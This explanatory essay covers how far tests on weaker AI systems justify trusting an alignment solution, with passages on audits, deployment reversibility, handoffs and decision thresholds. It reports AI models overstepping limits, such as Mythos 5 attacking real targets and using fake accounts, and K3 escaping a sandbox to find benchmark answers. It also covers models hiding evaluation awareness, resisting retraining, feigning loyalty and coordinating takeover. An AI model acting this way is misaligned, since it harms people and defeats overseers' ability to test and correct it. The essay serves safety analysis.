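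In July 2026, AISI set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. It also used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

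Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

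They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a developer might excuse a bad result because the model thought it was only a test, yet give full credit for a good result produced under the same belief.

Newer models behaved better than those involved in the incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. Better training would be a reason to trust the next model more, while awareness would mean that the test had become less useful. Both organisations have studied the case closely, but the scores alone do not show which explanation is right.

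Developers cannot reliably tell from a model's written reasoning how often it recognizes that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that when AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

Written reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence more generally. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is also a problem for the small-step argument, because if oversight gets weaker while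 capability grows, each step brings more changes that nobody can see.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, partly so that they can adjust its internal activity during tests. Researchers did this with Claude Mythos Preview. If evaluators suppress a model's recognition of a test and its behaviour stays the same, they have direct evidence that the behaviour does not depend on that recognition. But they have to be sure that they suppressed the right thing, and they can show that behaviour stays the same only in situations they are able to stage.

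### How often does an audit miss a fault?

A clean audit is reassuring only to the extent that the audit would have caught a fault. Auditors can estimate how likely an audit is to catch one by having colleagues plant a fault in a model, then trying to find it without knowing what it is. The share of faults they miss over many trials is their error rate.

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a trial of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams of auditors. Three teams found the objective. The fourth team did not, and it could only talk to the model, without examining its internal workings or training data. The trial showed that this access helps, but four teams and one planted fault are too few to establish an error rate.

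Larger trials would still leave part of the transfer problem unsolved. Researchers plant faults that they know how to create, in models that may be poor at hiding them. A fault that arose by accident in a much more capable model might be harder to find, and harder still if the model tried to conceal it. An error rate measured on planted faults is therefore better treated as an optimistic estimate for such a model than as an upper limit.

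Anthropic does not treat its audits as conclusive. Opus 4.5 scored very well on most of the company's alignment measures, but Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic's auditing cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. They add that models were not yet capable enough for faults like a tendency to blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. Current safety arguments rely heavily on this limit in capability.

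### Safe because weak

One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its current models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. The company bases this partly on its alignment tests and partly on its experience with earlier models, so a real safety argument already relies explicitly on transfer from weaker systems. The report says it could be wrong if a model's abilities and inclinations change suddenly with scale, or if evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

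The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says none of its conclusions changed.

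METR had given the same reason before, in its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. METR thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious. It still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were so limited.

If a model is too weak to do serious harm, that is a good reason to think it is safe, but the reason stops applying as its successors become more capable. Suppose that ten generations of models do no serious harm because none of them could have. A badly aligned series of equally weak models would have much the same record, so the record gives little reason to trust an eleventh generation that could do serious harm. Developers need evidence about that generation's motives or safeguards before models become that capable.

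It is getting harder to know when that will be. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 completed some tasks left unsolved by every public model METR had evaluated, and METR could not establish a limit from these tests alone. Drawing on other evidence, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

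By November, METR had much better access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is meant to warn of danger before it arrives, so passing it is consistent with low risk, but it suggests that developers may not be able to rely on their models' limits for much longer.

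### The step past human level

Geoffrey Irving thinks the most important evidence is missing. He runs research at Resolution, a nonprofit he co-founded, and was previously chief scientist of AISI and worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In June 2026, he told Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that the leading companies all have roughly the same plan, which is to try to give models a good character, have AI systems help supervise one another, and watch closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will.

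He expects a "phase shift" as models go from human level to superintelligence, and all existing data comes from before it. Human supervisors can often recognise a bad answer before the shift, but afterwards they will be grading models that are better at the task than they are, and training may reward answers that only look good. More experiments below human level would make researchers more certain about models in that range, but would not show what happens above it.

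Irving's distrust comes partly from experience. Around 2022, he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that answered factual questions and had learned fairly well not to say racist things. The team then trained it to write poetry too. It still answered questions properly, but it readily wrote horribly racist poems, because the good behaviour it had learned in answering questions had not carried over to the new task.

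Sparrow was primitive by today's standards, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better. *Teaching Claude Why* supports his view. The much more capable Claude 4 models also behaved well in conversation but failed when they had to act, so the problem did not disappear with scale. Better training then led them to behave well when acting too. In both cases, however, the developers saw the failure and could retrain the model, which they may be unable to do if a model above human level fails.

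Irving recalls sketching this disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. The two still disagree after years of experiments, as one would expect if the evidence so far fits both views.

Someone can also be pleased with today's models and still agree with Irving. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models seemed to him pretty well aligned. He found it hard to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a typical human, but he was still very worried about future models.

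### What experiments and proofs can settle

Irving thinks researchers should do more than wait for better models to test. Resolution plans to use scaled-down experiments and mathematical models that reproduce the particular difficulties of supervising something smarter than oneself. A useful result might show that one family of training methods fails at an obstacle that another overcomes, so companies would know which to abandon. AI systems can do much of this work by suggesting conjectures, looking for counterexamples and checking proofs.

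How far this could go depends on the kind of claim being checked. Carlsmith divides alignment research into work that people can check by experiment, work they can check by formal methods such as mathematical proof, and conceptual work, which they can check only by thinking about it. Researchers can test by experiment whether a set of training examples reduces deception on a given test, and they can use proof to check whether a supervision scheme must succeed under stated assumptions. It is largely a conceptual question whether good behaviour by a system that could not take over is a reason to trust one that could.

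Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds. He thinks experimental alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of judging. He is more worried about conceptual work, because thinking about a question is a comparatively weak way to check an answer.

He thinks progress is still possible despite this division. If developers can safely automate the experimental part, AI systems could run vast numbers of studies on how training generalises, how well supervision works and how to detect scheming. Those studies could reduce how much people have to settle by judgement. For example, they could show whether behaviour tends to change smoothly or abruptly as models become more capable, and whether predictions about the next model usually come true. A long run of successful predictions would be much better evidence that a solution will hold for stronger models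 than a long run of models that did no harm.

Proof has a different advantage, since a theorem remains true as systems become more capable, but it applies only where its assumptions hold. A proof that a supervision scheme keeps an AI system honest might assume that the supervisor makes few mistakes, or that training finds the behaviour that scores best. Someone would still have to show that these assumptions hold for a particular neural network, and for a network more capable than any yet tested, that again means extrapolating from weaker ones.

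## Which acceptance decisions can be undone?

If tests on weaker systems cannot settle whether a solution is sound, people will sometimes accept one that isn't. The harm depends partly on how they have used it by the time they find out. A researcher who tried an unsound method on a small model can delete the model, but a government that has handed its military planning to a system aligned by the same method may be unable to reverse that decision.

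To undo a decision, people must notice the error and still have time to act. Their means of correcting it, such as switching the system off or returning to an older one, must still work. The consequences of using them must also be tolerable, since a remedy that would bankrupt the company or shut down a country's hospitals may go unused. All four conditions must hold, so small doubts about each can add up to a large one. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that people can undo the decision is only about 66% (0.9⁴).

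Reversing a decision doesn't reverse everything that followed from it. A company that withdraws a model prevents any harm the model would have done later, but the code it has already written is still running.

### Research and training

Adopting a method in research is the easiest decision to undo. Researchers who lose confidence in the method can stop using it, and they lose only the time they spent on it. They may be slow to notice a mistaken assumption, though, if many papers share it. A method for checking other methods is harder to drop, because researchers would have to re-examine every result that relied on it.

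Training a large model with the method is harder to undo, but developers save checkpoints during training. They can return to the last checkpoint from before they used the method and train again from there, which takes some computing time and causes a delay. This doesn't require the flawed model's cooperation, because the old checkpoint is a separate file.

Retraining the flawed model is cheaper but less reliable. It may remove only the symptom developers tested for, as it did when Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its blackmail test. Retraining may also fail if models act to preserve their goals, a danger Apollo Research raised in October 2026.

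### Using the model inside the company

A company that gives a new model only to its own staff seems to have made a cautious choice, because it has no customers to compensate and can cut off access in minutes. OpenAI did something like this when it paused limited use of its model for long-running tasks.

Anthropic told Axios in November 2026 that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. One reason to agree is that an internal model can work on the things people would need to correct it, such as the monitoring software, the security of the servers and the training data for the next model. Outside users, who might have reported strange behaviour, never see the internal model.

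Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, gives the small-scale example of a programmer who lets Claude write most of a codebase. According to Anthropic's security tests, Claude could have planted vulnerabilities that the programmer would not notice. The programmer thinks Claude probably didn't, and carries on.

Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic. If the company discovered that a model had been planting flaws in its code for six months, it could switch the model off the same day. Finding the flaws might take much longer, and the staff would probably want help from another AI model.

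### Selling access

A developer that sells access to a model usually keeps control of the weights, the numbers that training sets inside the network. Customers use the model by sending requests to servers, so the developer can withdraw it from all customers at once.

Anthropic had to disable two models in June 2026. On June 9 it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

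Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It took effect immediately, and because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, it turned off both models for everyone that night. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

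The government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests.

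A developer can withdraw a widely used model within hours, but the June withdrawal was an easy case. The model had been on sale for three days, customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and the suspected fault was of a kind that outsiders can find by looking for it. Outsiders might find nothing to report in a model that behaved well until it had a chance to seize power.

The dispute over whether the recall was worth the disruption may be more relevant to future cases. Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow weakness. It thought applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases from every leading developer. Anthropic may well have been right about that weakness. But a developer could raise the same objection after a more serious discovery, when the evidence might be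 just as incomplete and many more customers might depend on the model.

### Publishing the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and programming interface on October 23, 2026, and could have withdrawn the model until it made the weights public on November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that Huawei had announced support for running the model on its chips.

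Moonshot can still shut down its own service, but it cannot recall the copies, which spread fast. Seven providers were offering the earlier Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on July 27, the day Moonshot published the model's weights, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. K3's licence requires larger businesses that sell the model as a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. That gives the company some influence over firms that respect the licence, but none over somebody with a private copy.

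Moonshot's model K3 drew scrutiny in August because it had escaped a test sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. Its weights were public by then. Open weights arguably help outsiders find such faults, because they can examine the model themselves. Moonshot can publish a better version, but it can't make anyone stop using the old one.

A developer therefore has to make its corrections before publishing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes one attempt. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws from 90.5% to 81%. K3, the model it replaces, had scored 33.3%. The correction made the new model less dangerous than it would have been, but it is still much better at hacking than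 K3.

Publishing these weights was irreversible, but it was probably not a critical try. If K3.1 Pro turns out to be misaligned, nobody can recall it, but people can still defend themselves against a model that is too weak to take over. They might not be able to defend themselves against a misaligned superintelligence with public weights. The danger can also grow after publication, because other people can train the model further or give it better tools. A developer deciding whether to publish therefore has to consider what the model might become, as well as what it can do when it is published.

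### When users cannot afford to stop

Firms can lose the ability to reverse a decision even when every technical remedy still works. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models with public weights. The committees warn that if these models become entrenched, removing them will take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

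One comparison is with telecoms equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Years later Congress had to pay to have it removed. The carriers could have removed the equipment at any time, but each purchase made removal more expensive.

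Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, are among the report's examples of companies that use Chinese models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Much of the use across the economy is hard to track, so a government that ordered the models removed would first have to find where they are used.

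The cost of replacing Huawei's equipment may be a poor guide to the cost of replacing a model. A firm can replace a model without physical work on phone masts, and may be able to switch in days if it uses the model through a standard interface. Switching would take longer if the firm had trained the model on its own data and built other software around the model's particular behaviour. The committees cite customisation as one reason these models are popular. The chairmen's estimate may also be too high, because they want to persuade Congress to act.

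Dependence on foreign AI models can be a national security concern, but misaligned models could create the same problem whichever country they came from. People tend to use a model for more things when it works well. If it has a hidden fault, they may discover it only after closing the office that used to do the work.

### Letting a model build its successor

A developer that finds a bad model today can go back to an earlier one, retrain or pause. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that a strongly superhuman system with the wrong aims might remove all of these options. Letting one model design the next makes this more likely, because people may understand each generation less well and have less time to study it.

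Lermen roughly estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would write about 10,000 times as much as a thousand people could read. The estimate assumes that each AI researcher produces 1,000 tokens a second, which comes to about a trillion tokens a day for all of them. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would read about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week.

People can supervise a research programme without reading everything, as managers of large human teams do. But the supervisors would have to rely on summaries, mostly from other AI systems, and those systems also need a sound alignment solution. Lermen adds that people tend to check less carefully after the first few rounds of work turn out well.

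The time available may shrink too. In Lermen's simple model, C is the ability of AI systems to do AI research, and it improves at a rate proportional to itself:

dC/dt = kC, so C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ

If AI systems' ability grows exponentially at a rate k, and people need a time T to find and correct a fault, ability grows by a factor of eᵏᵀ in the meantime. For example, if ability doubles every four months and people take a year, they face a system eight times as able as the one they accepted. Real progress may be slower, because experiments take time and chips are limited. Lermen's model assumes that AI systems overcome such bottlenecks, an assumption other researchers doubt. Even with slower growth, a fault that is easy to correct in one generation may be hard to correct two generations later.

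Old checkpoints still help if people keep them where newer models cannot alter them. But it is hard to know how far back to go. A fault that appears in the fourth generation may have entered in the first. A company that discards all four may fall more than a year behind its rivals, so it might discard only the fourth and hope the fault is new.

### When AI systems could resist correction

Correction also depends on whether AI systems could prevent it. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability of AI systems to disempower humanity if they tried. He thinks some kinds are easier to avoid than others.

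A single AI agent has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. Carlsmith hopes a strong enough outside world can prevent this kind of advantage, though that would be harder if one agent started far ahead or could quickly gain power by copying and improving itself.

The obvious way to restrain one powerful agent is to use others. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender, and supervising an assistant whose work no human can follow may require another AI. These agents might then be able to take over if they all cooperated. Carlsmith calls this a coordination advantage, and he expects some group of agents to gain one eventually if AI development continues unabated.

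People might delay this by relying more on tools that are not agents, and on technology whose properties they can verify themselves. They could also try to stop agents from communicating unobserved. Carlsmith thinks this could be an important defence against systems that are only somewhat superhuman, but doubts it would hold against much more capable ones.

Agents could also disempower people without cooperating. People would lose control if enough agents separately sought power within a short time, which Carlsmith calls a short-term correlation advantage. This is the hardest kind to avoid, since cutting communication between the agents doesn't prevent it. A war or a natural disaster might give many of them an opportunity at once. One agent's visible attempt might also prompt others to try.

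With a long-term correlation advantage, the agents could succeed even if their separate attempts were spread over a longer period. Carlsmith thinks this kind is easier to avoid than the short-term one, because people have more time to respond. If one agent escapes from its developer six months before another, people may have dealt with the first by the time the second escapes. They are much less likely to have done so if the escapes are only a few days apart.

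To judge whether an acceptance decision can be undone, people have to consider all the users together. Suppose a thousand firms run agents trained with the same unsound method. Any one firm can switch off its agent and carry on, perhaps with help from the others. But the agents share a fault, and if something triggers it in all of them in the same week, no unaffected firms will be left to help. Using several alignment methods would reduce this risk, provided they don't all depend on the same mistake.

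### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

People usually call decisions of this size handoffs. Kokotajlo distinguishes two kinds. In a trust-handoff, people put AI systems in a position to seriously harm them and rely on the systems choosing not to. In a decision-handoff, the systems make the decisions, either openly or because people approve whatever the systems recommend.

People can keep the legal right to overrule an AI system even after they have in practice handed it the decisions. Kokotajlo compares such people to a child king who trusts a grand vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

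In theory, either handoff can happen without the other. People might let AI systems make all the important decisions under controls good enough to stop any takeover attempt, though Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine. He expects a large trust-handoff to happen before people hand over the decisions, possibly long before.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from Kokotajlo's group, a company asks thousands of copies of one AI system to design and align a more capable successor in September 2027. In one ending, the systems are already on course to take over by then, but they pretend to be loyal. For months afterwards, executives and politicians argue about what to do and give orders that the systems obey. The story illustrates why obedience is weak evidence that people could still change course, though it is not evidence that events will unfold this way.

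A decision-handoff to a trustworthy system is easier to reverse. Kokotajlo's example is a nonprofit whose board appoints a chief executive who never lies and would leave if asked. The executive may still have different values from the board and lead the organisation in a direction the board never intended. The board can dismiss the executive, but only after it notices the change, and by then the money may be gone.

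One reader thought these terms were too slippery to be useful. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but people don't usually say that its shareholders have handed over trust to them. The reader also doubted that anyone will ever make a decision that clearly feels like handing over trust. The second point is more worrying, because people who don't recognise that a decision is irreversible have no reason to apply a stricter standard to it.

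Another reader suggested a third kind, an "epistemic handoff". A president might make every decision personally but rely on briefings and analyses from an AI system. This could be very hard to correct, because the president would probably learn about any error in the briefings from the same system.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems could become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people, and should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog would first want strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, and would want them to have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. People should also make high-stakes decisions in consultation with the systems for a period before handing over all such decisions.

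Bentham's Bulldog thinks even a gradual handoff would include distinct decisions, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system. If so, people would have chances to stop and check. But some of those decisions would be especially hard to reverse. One of the essay's more promising routes is to give political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they would make nearly all decisions. People who later regretted granting those rights would have to persuade an electorate in which they were a tiny minority.

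The essay also asks for systems that keep revising their values in response to new evidence, so that nobody locks in today's moral mistakes. Corrections would still be possible after the handoff, but people would depend on the AI systems to make them. If the systems' way of revising values was flawed, people would have no separate remedy.

### Three ways to hand over safety research

A developer could also give AI a smaller role than running society. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, considers how a company might hand its remaining safety work to AI agents. In a one-time handoff, the company trusts one AI system to do everything still needed to make superintelligence safe. In an iterated handoff, it trusts the system only to build a more capable successor, which takes over and may do the same. The company can also ask the system for advice on whether to trust it with either job.

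Clymer compares the company to a chief executive with an important project. The executive could hire an experienced manager, hire a recruiter to find one, or ask a credible friend who wants the job whether the friend would be good at it.

After a one-time handoff, people can reconsider very little. The iterated version gives each system a smaller task, and people can stop between generations if they still control the computers and understand enough to see a reason to stop. Otherwise, people make only the first decision and AI systems make the rest. Using an AI as an adviser gives people the most opportunity to reconsider, since they can reject its advice. But a scheming adviser would recommend itself, and Clymer points out that even with an honest one, developers may not know what it ought to consider. He would prefer to combine the approaches.

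Under Clymer's standard, handing over the work improves safety if the AI agents are more capable than the people they replace in every way that matters for the task, and also more trustworthy. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to verify than capability. As one safeguard, the agents could keep testing whether they could evade the controls on them, and raise an alarm when the controls were no longer good enough. People would also need a way to respond, such as an older system to fall back on and staff who could still use it.

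### Could AI systems hand decisions back?

A handoff need not be permanent. The 2026 essay *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AI systems might return decisions to people for several reasons. They might conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it or the danger that prompted it was smaller than people thought. They might finish a limited job, such as dealing with a rogue superintelligence, and stop there. Or they might find that going further would require them to become more capable, and that they could not make themselves trustworthy at that level.

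These are reasons for a well-aligned system to hand back power, so they help mainly when people were right to accept the alignment solution. The essay's last reason also applies when people were wrong to accept it, because a system might know it has the wrong aims and be honest enough to give up control for that reason. Developers could try to train for this, and it would be a valuable safeguard if it worked. But they would be relying on one part of the system's training to work when the rest had failed, and they could not safely test it in a system that really held power.

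The essay concludes that handback is likely enough that people should not dismantle their own institutions during a handoff. One reader replied that keeping the institutions would not be enough, because the people in them would lose the ability to do the work. People learn to judge difficult decisions by making them, and someone who only reviews an AI system's proposals gets no practice at coming up with alternatives or acting under pressure. Their reviews might still sound competent for years. Keeping people in practice would also seem more wasteful as the AI systems performed better.

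If that is right, people have to make sacrifices throughout the handoff to keep it reversible. For instance, a hospital that wanted to be able to return to human diagnosis would need doctors who still diagnosed some patients without AI, even if the AI did it better. Most hospitals would find that hard to justify to those patients.

### How reversible steps add up

Clymer doubts that people will leave the loop at a single moment. He imagines AI agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day while a human researcher still approves each deployment. At some point the researcher can no longer tell whether the agents are faking their safety results, and the approval becomes a formality.

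A series of steps that each look easy to reverse could leave a company with a decision that is hard to undo. Suppose that in January it lets a model write research code, and engineers check every change. By March they can't keep up, so a second copy of the model does the checking. In June the company lets the model maintain the monitoring software as well. By autumn the model is training its successor, and most of the engineers who used to do this work have moved to other jobs.

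At every stage the managers could go back a step. But in autumn, doing so would mean relying on code and monitoring software that the model maintains. To return to the way it worked the previous January, the company would need the engineers it no longer has, and they would have to check months of code that no person has read.

The disruption from undoing steps can add up in the same way. Suppose undoing each step would interrupt the company's work for a month, and the company could survive an interruption of three months. It could then undo any one step, or the first three together. The fourth step is no harder to undo than the others, but once the company has taken it, it could no longer survive undoing them all.

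To keep a decision reversible, people need to know how they would return to the last point at which they could correct the system without its help. If they don't know how, the next step is irreversible in practice, even if it is only a small change to somebody's job. Approving a project in stages helps only if they check at every stage that they still know how to return.

The table applies the four conditions to each decision, assuming that the alignment solution is unsound and that the fault is not obvious.

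| Decision | Would people notice the error? | Would they have time to act? | Would the means of correction work? | Could they afford to use them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a method in research | Often, unless other researchers share the same mistaken assumption | Yes | Yes, researchers can stop using it | Yes, though they may have to recheck other results |
| Training a model with it | Only if their tests cover the fault | Yes, while the model is too weak to escape | An old checkpoint would; retraining might not | Usually, at the price of computing time and delay |
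| Using the model internally | Perhaps, but no outside users can report it | Usually, with today's models | Yes, unless the model has weakened the monitoring or security | Yes for switching it off; checking its past work could cost far more |
| Selling access | Visible faults, probably; hidden ones, perhaps not | Yes with today's models, which a developer can withdraw within hours | Yes, while the developer controls every copy | Yes at first, but less easily as customers come to depend on it |
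| Publishing the weights | Perhaps sooner, because outsiders can examine the model | Not to recall it, once people have downloaded it | Only defences against the copies | No payment could guarantee the return of every copy |
| Letting the model build its successor | Less often as AI systems produce more than people can read | Less with each generation if progress speeds up | Only with a clean checkpoint and control of the computers | Only if they can give up several generations of progress |
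| Handing over strategic decisions | Hardly, if they depend on the same systems for information | Only if the systems act slowly enough | Only if the systems comply or people can overpower them | Only if people can still do the work themselves |

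## How sure should one be before accepting?

Tests can reduce doubt about an alignment solution but never remove it, so anyone who accepts one risks being wrong. How much doubt they should tolerate depends on how bad accepting a flawed solution would be compared with rejecting a sound one.

### The threshold

Let p be the probability that a solution is unsound, given all the evidence so far. Let L be the loss from false acceptance and C the loss from false rejection, in the same units, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If people accept, their expected loss is pL. If they reject, it is (1 − p)C, because rejection does harm only when the solution was sound. Accepting is the better choice when

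pL < (1 − p)C, which is the same as p < C/(C + L)

If the two errors are equally bad, people should accept any solution that is more likely sound than not. But if false acceptance would kill eight billion people, and false rejection would kill eight million by delaying new medicines, then false acceptance is 1,000 times as bad. In that case, people should accept only if the probability that the solution is unsound is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

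*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same formula for quality control in industry. The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer how a company weighs the two errors from the level of doubt it accepts. A company that accepts a solution with 5% doubt is behaving as if false acceptance were only 19 times as bad as false rejection, even if no one there has considered that ratio.

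The ratio of 1,000 is only an illustration, since estimates of C vary enormously. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more.

### How quickly tests reduce doubt

Suppose a solution is as likely to be sound as unsound, and that 99% of sound solutions and 10% of unsound ones pass a certain test. Out of 1,000 solutions of each kind, 990 sound ones and 100 unsound ones would pass. A solution that has passed once therefore has about a 9% chance (100/1,090) of being unsound.

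If the tests are independent, each further pass multiplies the odds that the solution is sound by 9.9. The chance that it is unsound falls to about 1% after two passes and to 0.103% after three, slightly above the 0.0999% threshold. A fourth pass lowers it to 0.01%, but about 4% of sound solutions would fail at least one of the four tests.

The starting odds matter too. Someone who initially gave the solution only a 1% chance of being sound would want six passes. Still, if developers really had independent tests this good, a strict standard would require little extra testing. If false acceptance were ten times worse, they would need only about one more test.

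People learn much less from many real tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Suppose a model produces a harmful output either once in 1,000 attempts or once in 2,000, and nobody knows which. After 520 attempts with no harmful output, even odds would shift only to about 56 to 44 in favour of the safer rate. One harmful output in the same 520 attempts would be somewhat stronger evidence for the higher rate.

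A long run of clean results is stronger evidence that a solution is sound if unsound solutions often fail tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a naive safety case in which a misaligned AI has a 1% chance of misbehaving on any given task. After about a thousand tasks without misbehaviour, an initial 50% probability that the AI is misaligned falls to less than 1 in 20,000. But the calculation assumes that a misaligned AI misbehaves at the same rate in tests and in real use. An AI that could recognise tests and wanted to pass them would behave well on all thousand tasks.

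### When every test misses the same fault

Now suppose that 1% of unsound solutions have a fault that no test of this kind can catch, while the other 99% still have a 10% chance of passing each test. The probability that the solution is unsound is then about 10% after one pass, 2% after two and 1.1% after three. Further passes cannot bring it below about 1%, which is ten times the threshold.

After that, each further pass makes it slightly more likely that the solution has the undetectable fault, because a sound solution has a 1% chance of failing each test by bad luck, while one with that fault never fails. After 458 passes in a row, the odds that the solution is sound would be back to even.

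In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same effect in police identity parades. From published experiments, they estimated that a witness picks out a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then assumed that 1% of parades are so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make a court 95% sure of guilt. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased in this way, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues think this vindicates a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which the court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn.

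| L/C | Highest acceptable doubt | Passes needed if tests are independent | Sound solutions rejected as a result | Passes needed if 1% of unsound solutions pass every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 2 | 2% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 3 | 3% | No number is enough |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 4% | No number is enough |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 7 | 7% | No number is enough |

To meet the 0.1% threshold, developers would need to know that fewer than about one unsound solution in 1,000 passes every check. This would be hard to show directly. If they planted faults in models and caught every one, they would need to catch about 3,000 to be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 faults of that kind.

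Making the tests different from each other would help more. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models AI systems that review one another's work. If the reviewers share a component, such as an underlying model, they will sometimes all miss a fault for the same reason, and adding more reviewers of that kind cannot push the miss rate below the rate of these shared misses. If that rate is 1%, two reviewers that share nothing and each miss 5% of faults would do better than any number of reviewers that share the component, because together they would miss 0.25%. That figure depends on the two reviewers missing faults independently, which *Who Audits Whom* treats as an assumption because some faults are hard for every reviewer to find.

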